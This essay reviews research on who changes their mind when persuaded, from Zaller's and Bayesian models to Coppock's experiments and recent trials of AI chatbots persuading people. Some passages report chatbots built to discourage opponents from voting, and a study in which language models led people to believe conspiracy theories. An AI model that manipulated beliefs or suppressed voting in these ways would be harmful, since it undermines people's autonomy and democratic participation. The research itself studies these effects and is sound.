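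One of their own experiments tested whether involvement makes moderates harder to persuade. The 255 students held moderate positions on four topics. Two of these, the merits of the German general Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian, mattered little to them. The other two mattered more and concerned what students expected of themselves as men or women, such as finding a well-paid occupation. Two weeks after giving their views, about half the students read short messages opposing those views, and the rest read irrelevant ones. The share who moved towards the message was higher among those who had read it, by 45 to 50 percentage points on the unimportant topics but only 22 to 25 points on the important ones. The students presumably also knew much less about the comedian than about their own careers, so they may have moved because they were unsure and not because they didn't care.

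### Zaller's model and a different middle

Zaller's receive-accept-sample model begins with the fact that a message can't persuade someone it never reaches. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, reproduces the model's axioms. The more attention people pay to an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives Zaller's equation:

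Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

As political awareness rises, people become more likely to receive a message, but those whose predispositions go against it become less likely to accept it once they receive it. In the invented numbers below, an opposed person's chance of accepting a message they receive falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1 as awareness rises, while a sympathetic person's stays at 0.9.

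| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of change if predisposed against it | Chance of change if predisposed towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Among people inclined to oppose a message, those who follow politics moderately closely change their minds the most. Suppose one party makes a new argument for a vaccine mandate. A supporter of the other party who never follows the news doesn't hear it. An activist in that party hears it and immediately sees her side's objections to it. A supporter who half-listens to the radio on the way to work may hear it and find it reasonable.

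People in this persuadable middle are moderately aware, but their views need not be moderate, since the radio listener could be a firm opponent of mandates. Among people who lean towards the message but have not yet adopted its position, there is no peak, and change keeps rising with awareness. The peak should also disappear in an experiment that makes everyone read the message, because reception is then close to 1 for everyone. Among those opposed to the message, the least aware should move most in that experiment.

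In *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter of his 1992 book, Zaller argues that people hold a mix of considerations for and against a policy, and that their attitude changes when the balance changes. Suppose a moderate has five considerations in favour of a vaccine and five against, and an article adds two in favour. The favourable share rises from 50% to 7 in 12, or 58%. An opponent with one in favour and nine against who accepts the same two points goes from 10% to 3 in 12, or 25%, which is almost twice the moderate's shift. If she accepts only one, she goes to 2 in 11, or 18%, and moves about as far as the moderate. If she accepts neither, she doesn't move. Opponents have more room to change but are less inclined to accept what they hear, and the model doesn't determine which of these matters more.

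The pattern also depends on how intense the messages are and how familiar the issue is, as Zaller explains in the next chapter, *Tests of the one-message model*. According to *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests his theory, he expects two competing intense campaigns to polarise opinion along party lines, especially among the most politically aware. The American debate over Covid vaccines in 2021 was probably closer to this than to a single message spreading quietly through the public.

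Enns objects that the equation leaves out the messages from the other side. If the news contains 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones, a person with a 0.1 chance of receiving each will receive about 2 liberal messages and 1 conservative one, while a person with a 0.9 chance will receive about 18 and 9. Both receive twice as many liberal messages as conservative ones. If people respond to the proportion rather than the number, the opinions of the most and least aware should move together. Enns found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War and defence spending, using education as one of his measures of awareness. His evidence concerns how opinion changes over months and years, so it is of little use for judging the effect of one article, but it gives a reason to doubt that the moderately aware are always the most persuadable.

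In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) defended the core of the model but conceded that he had overstated how much political leaders shape public opinion. Some opinions, such as hatred of taxes, are hard for leaders to move. He also accepted evidence that partisans often adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in survey answers may therefore affect behaviour less than the model implies.

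### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating puts stance and certainty into one formula. Suppose a person's view of a vaccine is a best guess on a scale from 0 to 100, with some uncertainty around it. A message supports a particular position on the same scale, and the person regards it as more or less reliable. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the new best guess is a weighted average of the old one and the message's position, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. The shift is

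shift = K × (message position − prior position)

where

K = prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain someone is. K lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 for someone very sure of their view and close to 1 for someone with hardly any view.

Take a message at 90 with a standard deviation of 30, so its variance is 900.

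| Person | Prior position | Prior standard deviation | K | Distance to message | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50 | 20 | 400 / 1,300 = 0.31 | 40 | 12.3 |
| Firm opponent | 10 | 10 | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| Less firm opponent | 10 | 15 | 225 / 1,125 = 0.20 | 80 | 16.0 |
| Firm supporter | 80 | 10 | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The two opponents have the same stance and read the same message, differing only in how certain they are. One moves less than the moderate, and the other moves more.

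An opponent therefore moves more because she starts further from the message, but less if she is also surer of her view. If she were as unsure as the moderate, with a standard deviation of 20, she would move 24.6 points, twice as far as he does. The two move equally when her standard deviation is about 12.8. The moderate moves more if hers is lower than that, which fits what Jiang and colleagues reported on Twitter, and she moves more if it is higher. Coppock's finding that everyone moves by about the same amount would require certainty to offset distance almost exactly, at least for these two groups. So we can't use the theory to predict who moves most unless we know how much surer opponents are.

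The formula also assumes that everyone finds the message equally reliable, which is unlikely because an opponent may distrust the newspaper or the health agency behind it. If the less firm opponent gives the message a standard deviation of 60 instead of 30, her shift falls from 16 points to 4.7, and the moderate again moves further than she does. The formula may be too flexible, since a researcher who chooses the message variance after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. It makes a real prediction only if someone measures certainty and trust separately. In this simple form, it also cannot produce the hardening that Muzafer Sherif described, because nobody moves away from the message.

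Real conversations look less orderly. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people talk with an AI model that argued against their view, and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups. In 44, people's opinions barely moved, while in the other 40 they moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The sorting method, k-means, always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so people may not come in two distinct types. The drift back is harder to reconcile with the formula, because a run of messages at 90 should bring someone steadily closer to 90 unless later arguments are so weak that they count as evidence for the other side.

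Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener that applies Bayesian updating to a network of related beliefs. For example, its belief about whether social media make people stupid depends partly on its belief about whether short videos reduce attention span. An AI judge scored its conversations at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing the same role. This suggests that some form of Bayesian model can imitate how people change their minds, but the simulation is much more complex than the formula above and does not test it.

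### Are extreme views held with more certainty?

People generally say they are less sure of moderate views than of extreme ones. *Extremists are more confident*, by Heinzelmann and Tran, found this pattern in five studies, with confidence rising towards both ends of the scale. In the pilot study, 79 people recruited online rated 32 moral claims about genetic technology and said how confident they were in each answer. The correlation between extremity and confidence was 0.63 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, and that is strong for data of this kind. *Decisions among the Undecided*, a study of voters, found that people with more extreme feelings about the candidates were more confident in their vote. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that both strong supporters and strong critics of science were more confident that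 they understood it.

Some of this link may come from how the questions are asked. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" mixes extremity with certainty, since a person who is sure of a mild view may well tick "strongly agree" to show that certainty. Asking about confidence can also change the answers. In two of the three experiments in *Rating our certainty* (2026), people gave more extreme ratings of how much they liked or agreed with something when they also had to rate their confidence. In the third, age estimates became slightly less extreme. This seems unlikely to account for a correlation as high as 0.63, but it could inflate one.

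Klein and Stavrova (2023), in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, followed about 16,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for up to 13 years. On issues from income redistribution to euthanasia, people who began with extreme views changed more than moderates did and tended to drift towards the middle, the opposite of what we would expect if people held extreme views more firmly. However, someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, and regression to the mean produces the same drift. The researchers tried to limit regression to the mean by averaging related questions and using many rounds of the survey. The study also tracked changes over years of ordinary life, not responses to a particular message, so an extreme view could resist a single article and still fade over a decade.

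Certainty also does not always make a view harder to change. Psychologists have long found that people who are sure of their attitudes are more resistant to attacks on them. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes instead that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, which need not be resistance. If so, even a good measure of certainty would not be enough to predict who will change their mind.

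The larger difficulty for the Bayesian formula is that it requires uncertainty in points, while people report their confidence in words. In the worked example, where the moderate's standard deviation is 20 points, the middle moves most only if the opponent's is below about 12.8, or at least 36% smaller. Extreme people tend to call themselves more confident, but that correlation doesn't show how many points of uncertainty separate "fairly confident" from "very confident", so opponents could be above or below the 12.8-point threshold.

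## The case that everyone moves by about the same amount

Theory alone doesn't settle who moves most, so Coppock rests his case for roughly equal movement on experiments.

### What parallel persuasion means

In a 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock distinguishes two versions of his thesis. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He drops it because a large enough experiment will find some difference, such as an effect of 3 percentage points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The weak version is that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions. He defends a claim between the two, that effects differ somewhat from group to group but rarely by enough to matter politically.

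The effects are usually small. An opinion article or a video advert typically moves people by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days. According to EGAP's profile *Alexander Coppock*, his finished book brings together 23 randomised experiments.

One experiment used a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, who wanted to replace the American income tax with a flat rate of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 people from an online labour market either to read the article or not, and repeated the experiment with journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among people who had not read the article, Republicans rated the tax higher than Democrats did, by over a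 point in the online sample and about 2.5 points among the professionals. The article raised both parties' ratings by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The thesis covers arguments and evidence, which Coppock calls persuasive information, but not group cues, which are signals about which side a policy belongs to. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary uncle who argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. His progressive niece likes the wall even less afterwards, because she now associates it with people like him, and her affection for him drops from 90 out of 100 to 8. But some of his arguments persuade her despite her anger, and her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25.

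In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of his book that Coppock published, five political scientists ask how much this exclusion limits the thesis. Eunji Kim points out that most persuasive messages today contain group cues. Slanted vaccine news does, since readers can see which outlet it comes from. The arguments in such an article might therefore move everyone alike while the outlet's name puts off readers on one side, and the Twitter study could not have separated these effects.

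John Sides asks a harder question in the same discussion: if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, is that still parallel? Coppock's own examples leave a good deal of room. Between 2001 and 2017, American support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 of the demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. He calls the overall pattern very similar across groups, yet Democrats moved nearly twice as fast. (He also warns that such trends show neither what caused the change nor whether the same people stayed in each party.)

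Similar movement is also not what we would automatically expect from people who interpret evidence in the same way. Coppock describes climate sceptics who give climate change a 1% chance of being real. They think that a scientific report would almost certainly announce warming either way, with a probability of 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, their new belief after reading such a report is

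(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0101

which is a rise of about a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who starts at 50% and interprets the report in exactly the same way goes to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), or 50.25%, and so moves 25 times as far. When people express a belief as a probability, a shared reading of the evidence favours the middle. Support for a policy is not a probability, so the example doesn't contradict the experiments, but it does mean that "everyone learns in the same way" and "everyone moves by the same amount" are separate claims.

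### 59 experiments with campaign adverts

The largest single test of the thesis is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch current adverts from the presidential campaign or an advert for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. By election day, 34,000 people had taken part in 59 experiments on 49 adverts.

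Most persuasion studies differ from each other in several ways at once. If an attack advert works in one study and a positive advert fails in another, the reason could be the advert, the audience, the year or the questionnaire. Here the design was the same every week, so only the adverts, the timing and the sample of people changed.

On average, an advert moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects varied modestly between experiments, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes.

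Party differences were also small. Compared with Republicans, Democrats moved 0.035 points further and independents moved 0.023 points further. Chance could easily account for both gaps. Independents are this study's closest equivalent to a middle group, and Coppock and colleagues conclude that they do not appear more malleable than partisans.

The effects are less even when the results are split by which side the advert favoured. Among Democrats, pro-Democratic adverts moved ratings by 0.11 points in the intended direction, while pro-Republican adverts had an effect of −0.03, close to zero. Republicans responded about equally to both kinds. The Democratic result suggests that supporters sometimes move more than opponents, which fits neither the view that everyone moves equally nor the view that moderates move most.

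Coppock and colleagues also tested whether the effects were identical across groups, defined by party and by whether people lived in a closely contested state. They found no evidence of differences in the effects on voting intentions (P = 0.96), but the data clearly rejected identical effects on candidate ratings (P = 0.0002). The estimated standard deviation of the effects on ratings was 0.15 points, three times the average effect. The researchers reply that even an effect two standard deviations above the average would be modest on a five-point scale. That is a fair answer to a campaign manager who hopes to find a group that one advert will win over, but it is less helpful for deciding who moves most, because that depends on how large the differences are relative to the average.

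Party is also an imperfect measure of prior stance. Many Republicans disliked Donald Trump in the spring of 2016, and an independent may already have detested one candidate. In the experiments, party made little difference to how far people moved, but the experiments did not group people by what they already thought of the candidate.

### Does opposing information backfire?

Backfire, or backlash, occurs when information against people's view makes them hold that view more strongly. If it were common, the weak version of Coppock's thesis would be false. In *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for it in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no evidence of it.

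The death penalty experiment revisited a famous 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper concluded that evidence about capital punishment drove supporters and opponents further apart. The original study relied on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock kept those questions but also measured people's attitudes before and after, and randomly varied how many of two research reports supported the death penalty and how many opposed it. This let them compare the attitudes of people who saw different evidence, without relying on people to judge how much their own minds had changed.

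Their online appendix separates people whose attitudes were extreme beforehand from those whose attitudes were moderate. "Extreme" means the top or bottom quarter of the sample, and "moderate" means everyone else. The table gives the effects adjusted for people's earlier answers and personal characteristics. The minimum wage information came from videos, and the death penalty effects are per research report.

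| Outcome | Direction of information | Effect on extreme group | Effect on moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage, in dollars | For a rise | +0.71 | +1.73 |
| | Against a rise | −1.54 | −1.01 |
| Support for a rise (1–7) | For a rise | +0.60 | +0.61 |
| | Against a rise | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | For | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| | Against | −0.20 | −0.13 |
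| Belief that it reduces crime (1–7) | For | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| | Against | −0.31 | −0.24 |

All but one of the effects run in the direction of the information, and the exception is practically zero. Most of the gaps between the groups are small compared with their uncertainty. The clearest gap is in the first row, where videos in favour of a rise moved the moderate group by about a dollar more than the extreme group. The reported standard errors suggest that this is unlikely to be chance, even with eight comparisons. But the moderate group did not consistently move more. The same videos moved both groups equally on the 1–7 question, and the opposing videos moved the extreme group's preferred wage further, though not by a statistically clear margin.

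These groups don't match the usual meaning of prior stance very well. When shown no favourable or opposing videos, the moderate group averaged about 5.2 out of 7 on raising the minimum wage, so it was in the middle of the sample but leaned towards support. The extreme group combines firm supporters with firm opponents, and averaging over both could hide a difference between them.

The gun control experiment comes closer to the Twitter study's way of sorting people by consistency. Guess and Coppock separated the 839 people whose earlier answers were all for or all against gun control from the 1,213 whose answers were mixed. A summary of research linking strict gun laws to more gun crime lowered support for stricter laws by 10 percentage points among people with mixed answers, but did not lower it among people with consistent ones. Jiang and colleagues would predict this. However, the gap did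 not appear on a broader scale of several gun control questions, or when the summary reported the opposite finding, so this is one suggestive result among many.

The appendix also contains one apparent case of backfire. Among the 355 people who cared little about gun control, the evidence against it seemed to raise support on the broader scale. The result is weak and is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The same people became less supportive when the measure was the simple question of whether they supported stricter laws.

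Guess and Coppock's results make a strong case that backfire is unusual, but they support the idea of equal movement less than they may seem to. If moderates move by 10 points and opponents by 2, there is no backfire, but moderates have moved five times as far. Andrew Little, another critic in Coppock's discussion, argues that people who reason towards the conclusion they prefer will often respond less to unwelcome information. The Twitter study likewise reported weak rather than reversed effects on committed users.

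### A chatbot trial with parents

Conversations with AI about vaccines are a more direct test, because they address vaccination itself and have much larger effects than a campaign advert. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada who had a child old enough for the vaccine who had not received it, or might not have. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical and several other cancers.

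In a first survey, parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year, from 0 to 100, and averaged 27. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. The first received no message, and the second read government health information for at least three minutes. The other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed to persuade them. It had information on each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. In one group the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and in the other it kept to three sentences at a time.

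| Group | Effect straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | +13.5 points (d = 0.53) | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 points (d = 0.48) | +3.3 | +3.7 |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 points (d = 0.33) | +3.8 | +3.0 |

The effects are differences from the group that received no message, and d is the same difference in standard deviations. By 45 days, only the government information still had a statistically detectable effect. The chatbots may still have had an effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the usual-style chatbot (roughly the range of effects consistent with the data) ran from −0.05 to 7.46 points. None of the messages detectably increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

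Sehgal and colleagues report that the immediate effects did not vary significantly with parents' demographics or "baseline beliefs". It would be easy to take this as evidence that hesitant and firmly opposed parents moved alike, but the researchers didn't test that. They tested 13 characteristics:

- the parent's age, gender, race and self-rated health
- country, and whether the family lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside
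- religiosity and political orientation
- familiarity with AI, use of it and trust in it
- whether the parent, and separately the child, had received a Covid vaccine.

The list doesn't include parents' initial intention to give the HPV vaccine or their score on a general scale of vaccine hesitancy. The researchers measured both and used the first to make their estimates more precise, but they didn't report whether the effect varied with either. The closest substitute is probably whether the parent had been vaccinated against Covid, which made no detectable difference to the effect. But a parent who got the Covid vaccine under pressure from an employer may still be firmly against the HPV vaccine.

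Dropout also makes the result harder to interpret. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started the second survey but left before giving their new intention, compared with 11 in the group without a message and 9 in the group that read government information. Parents who gave no second answer were slightly more vaccine-hesitant than those who did. If the chatbots drove away some of the parents who were hardest to persuade, the remaining parents would look more alike than the full group was. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, which solves the problem only if what they knew about those parents was enough to predict their answers.

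### What happens when people expect bias

A second AI study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), is relevant to Coppock's thesis because it adds the kind of group cue that he leaves out. In it, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim that they accepted but most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The chatbot tried to change their minds over three rounds.

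Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician the participant was more likely to distrust. Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive (confidence interval 16% to 40%).

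That percentage may be too low. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, and it included only people who had agreed with the claim at least moderately, so some of the 1.20-point drop could be regression to the mean. If 0.20 points of the drop would have happened anyway in both groups, the conversation itself caused a drop of 1.00 point without the warning and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34%.

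DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warning's effect between strong partisans and people with weaker party ties. The effect also didn't vary detectably with how much people distrusted the other party, trusted AI or thought they knew about the topic. This suggests that doubts about a source weaken its influence on many kinds of people, but it doesn't show that strong and weak partisans were equally open to the chatbot's arguments, because these results concern only the effect of the warning. Everyone had also started out agreeing with the mistaken claim, so the researchers could not compare them with people in the middle or on the other side.

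### Could these studies have missed a difference?

Failing to detect a difference between groups does not show that there is none. The HPV trial, for example, could easily have missed a large one. With about 325 parents in each group, the confidence interval for the usual-style chatbot's immediate effect runs from 7.6 to 16.7 points, a margin of error of about 4.6 points. Comparing the effect in one half of the parents with the effect in the other half doubles that margin to about 9 points. If the chatbot had moved one half by 16 points and the other by 8, the trial would more likely than not have found no significant difference between them.

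Defenders of parallel persuasion can reply that pooling many experiments overcomes this problem. Coppock and colleagues add that small studies, viewed individually, make effects look more varied than they are. Only four of their 59 estimates for candidate ratings were statistically significant on their own. One was a large effect in the intended direction, and the other three were in the wrong direction. Had journals published only those four, theorists might have tried to explain why adverts backfire in May but work in October. Together, the 59 estimates look much more like small effects plus random noise.

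The pooled data limit how much the effect could differ between parties. The confidence interval for independents compared with Republicans runs from about −0.08 to 0.12 points, and for Democrats compared with Republicans from about −0.03 to 0.10. The rating scale spans 4 points, so these intervals rule out an average gap of much more than 3% of the scale. But 0.12 points is more than twice the average effect of an advert, so independents could still have moved several times as far as Republicans.

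That distinction matters when we apply the conclusion to AI. An advert moved people by about 1% of the scale, while the chatbot moved parents by about 12%. If the gap between groups stays at 3% of the scale or less for any message, it is small compared with the chatbot's effect. If the gap grows in proportion to the effect, a chatbot could move one group by 8% of the scale and another by 24%. We can't determine which is right from data on adverts.

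*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) pooled an even larger archive of 146 experiments on 617 adverts from Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advert moved voting intentions by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election, and the standard deviation between adverts was roughly half the average. This variation is between adverts, so it doesn't show how much people differ in their responses. An archive of this size could place tight limits on differences by prior stance if the surveys had recorded respondents' stances before showing the advert. Some AI experiments have recorded prior stance, and several of them report that opponents and supporters respond differently.

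## The case that AI moves opponents' opinions and supporters' actions

Several AI experiments asked people for their views before a chatbot tried to persuade them, so researchers can compare opponents with supporters. The results suggest that talking with a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who disagree with it and gets people who already agree to vote, sign or give. The evidence is stronger for the effect on opinions than for the effect on actions. We can't learn much about people in the middle, because most of the experiments didn't treat them as a separate group.

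### Chatbots in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments from the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. They also named the policy issue, or the personal quality in a candidate, that mattered most to them. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. After three rounds of messages on the chosen topic, everyone answered the questions again.

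The Canadian experiment set the Liberal Mark Carney against the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish one set the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski against the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. Nobody in these experiments had a neutral conversation. The main results therefore show how far apart people ended up depending on which of the two chatbots they met:

| Gap between the two chatbots | United States | Canada | Poland |
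|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference (0–100) | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | 3.1 percentage points | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki | 2.2 percentage points | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot could add little.

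These gaps can't show whether opponents moved further than supporters. Suppose a Trump supporter would end up 4 points higher after talking to the Trump chatbot than after the Harris one. The Harris chatbot may have lowered her score by 3 points and the Trump chatbot raised it by 1, or each may have moved it by 2. To tell these cases apart, the team measured how much people's answers changed between the first survey and the second. In all three countries, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further than those who had supported the candidate.

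In the best-known result from the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to her chatbot. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports this result and puts it at about four times the average effect of a traditional political advert. The study's main statistical model fits that account. In the model, the gap between the two chatbots was 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average and 2.1 points for someone equally far to the Harris side, so the choice of chatbot had a larger effect on Trump supporters. In Canada and Poland, the gap did not vary detectably with people's first preference.

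Most supporters started at or very near their end of the scale, so they had much less room to move than opponents did. This weakens the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't affect the finding that opponents moved.

The experiments also give some idea of why opponents moved. When the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the paper's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the team argues that this contradicts theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that loyalty keeps people from accepting unwelcome facts. The results count against the strongest form of those theories. But the reductions are averages over supporters and opponents, so they don't establish that facts moved opponents in particular.

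### Did supporters become more likely to vote?

Trump and Harris supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated themselves slightly more likely to vote than those who talked to the opponent's. The difference was 2.2 points out of 100 for Trump supporters and 2.1 for Harris supporters. At least half of each group had answered 100 before the conversation. Among the rest, the differences were larger, at 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

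However, the American chatbots gave supporters and opponents different messages. Each chatbot was told which candidate the person favoured and instructed to make supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely. The Trump chatbot therefore encouraged Trump supporters to vote and discouraged Harris supporters from voting. The discouragement seems to have failed, because opponents' likelihood of voting barely changed. But this doesn't show that supporters are easier to mobilise than opponents, because the chatbots never encouraged opponents to vote. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, political communication researchers who reviewed the paper, raised this problem, and Lin and colleagues added a note acknowledging it.

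The result also did not replicate consistently. In Canada, neither candidate's chatbot detectably raised voting likelihood among that candidate's supporters. In Poland, Trzaskowski's chatbot raised it by 4.4 points among his supporters. Nawrocki's supporters showed no significant change, and the estimate was slightly negative.

Canadian supporters who started below the median rose by about 5.5 points between their first and second answers. This is poor evidence of mobilisation, because regression to the mean would produce the same rise. Regression to the mean would also explain why Carney supporters who started at 100 fell by 1.2 points after talking to his chatbot.

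If opponents change their minds and supporters become keener to vote, both changes should affect how people say they would vote. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with a pro-Trump one. Neither increase differed detectably between Harris supporters and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gains came from winning over some opponents and persuading some lukewarm supporters to turn out.

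That may be right, but an experiment too small to find a difference would give the same result. For the Harris chatbot, the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −2.0 to 1.7 percentage points. The average rise was 2.1 points, so one group could have moved by about 3 points and the other by about 1.

### A ballot question on psychedelic drugs

Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that comes closer to separating moderates from people with strong views on either side. In the week before the 2024 election, they recruited 501 people in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise and regulate some psychedelics. Participants rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and the team sorted them into strong opponents, strong supporters and everyone in between.

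The researchers assigned strong opponents of the measure to either a chatbot that argued for it or a control group, and strong supporters to either a chatbot that argued against it or a control group. Everyone in between talked with a persuasive chatbot, which argued for the measure in some conversations and against it in others.

| Prior stance | People | What the figure compares | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
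|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | Chatbot arguing for, compared with control | +14.8 points | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| In between | 193 | Chatbot arguing for, compared with chatbot arguing against | +22.7 points | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strongly for | 209 | Chatbot arguing against, compared with control | −5.6 points | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The middle has the largest figure in this table, but we can't rank the three groups from these numbers as they stand. The 22.7 points is the difference between two sets of people whom chatbots pushed in opposite directions, while each of the other two figures compares people pushed in one direction with people who weren't pushed.

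The experiment is good evidence that people with extreme stances can move. In both extreme groups, the chatbot argued against participants' views, and participants had room to move across nearly the whole scale. Each group also had a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. Even if the true figure is near the bottom of the confidence interval, a 14.8-point shift among people who began strongly opposed is hard to reconcile with the idea that committed opponents are almost immovable.

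The two extremes may not be equally open to persuasion. Strong opponents moved 9.3 points more than strong supporters, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that supporters of legalisation know more about the subject, and another is that the chatbot had better arguments on one side. An experiment with 99 people in one of the groups can't distinguish between these explanations.

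People's opinions on related drug policies suggest that they were responding to the arguments and not just trying to please the chatbot. Among strong opponents, support for legalising psychedelics in general rose by 17.2 points and support for legalising drugs overall rose by 7.6, while opinions on cannabis did not change detectably. Someone who only wanted to seem agreeable would probably have become more favourable to cannabis too.

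### Opponents who change their minds

The idea that a chatbot can shift people with entrenched views became prominent in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a study of people who believed conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up 64% sure. The effect was still present two months later and also appeared among people with very strong beliefs.

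Later work has supported the finding and begun to explain it. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues cite a follow-up by Costello and co-authors in which GPT-4 was ineffective when instructed not to use facts or evidence. They also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which talking to an AI again reduced conspiracy beliefs, and it made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. But a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that language models could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

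The original study's main results concern people who already believed a theory, and it was not designed to compare opponents with moderates. It shows that committed people can change their views, but not that they change them more than people who are unsure.

More direct evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger set of experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the most persuasive version of the AI could shift opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The average includes the people who disagreed, so everyone else must have moved by less than 16 points on average.

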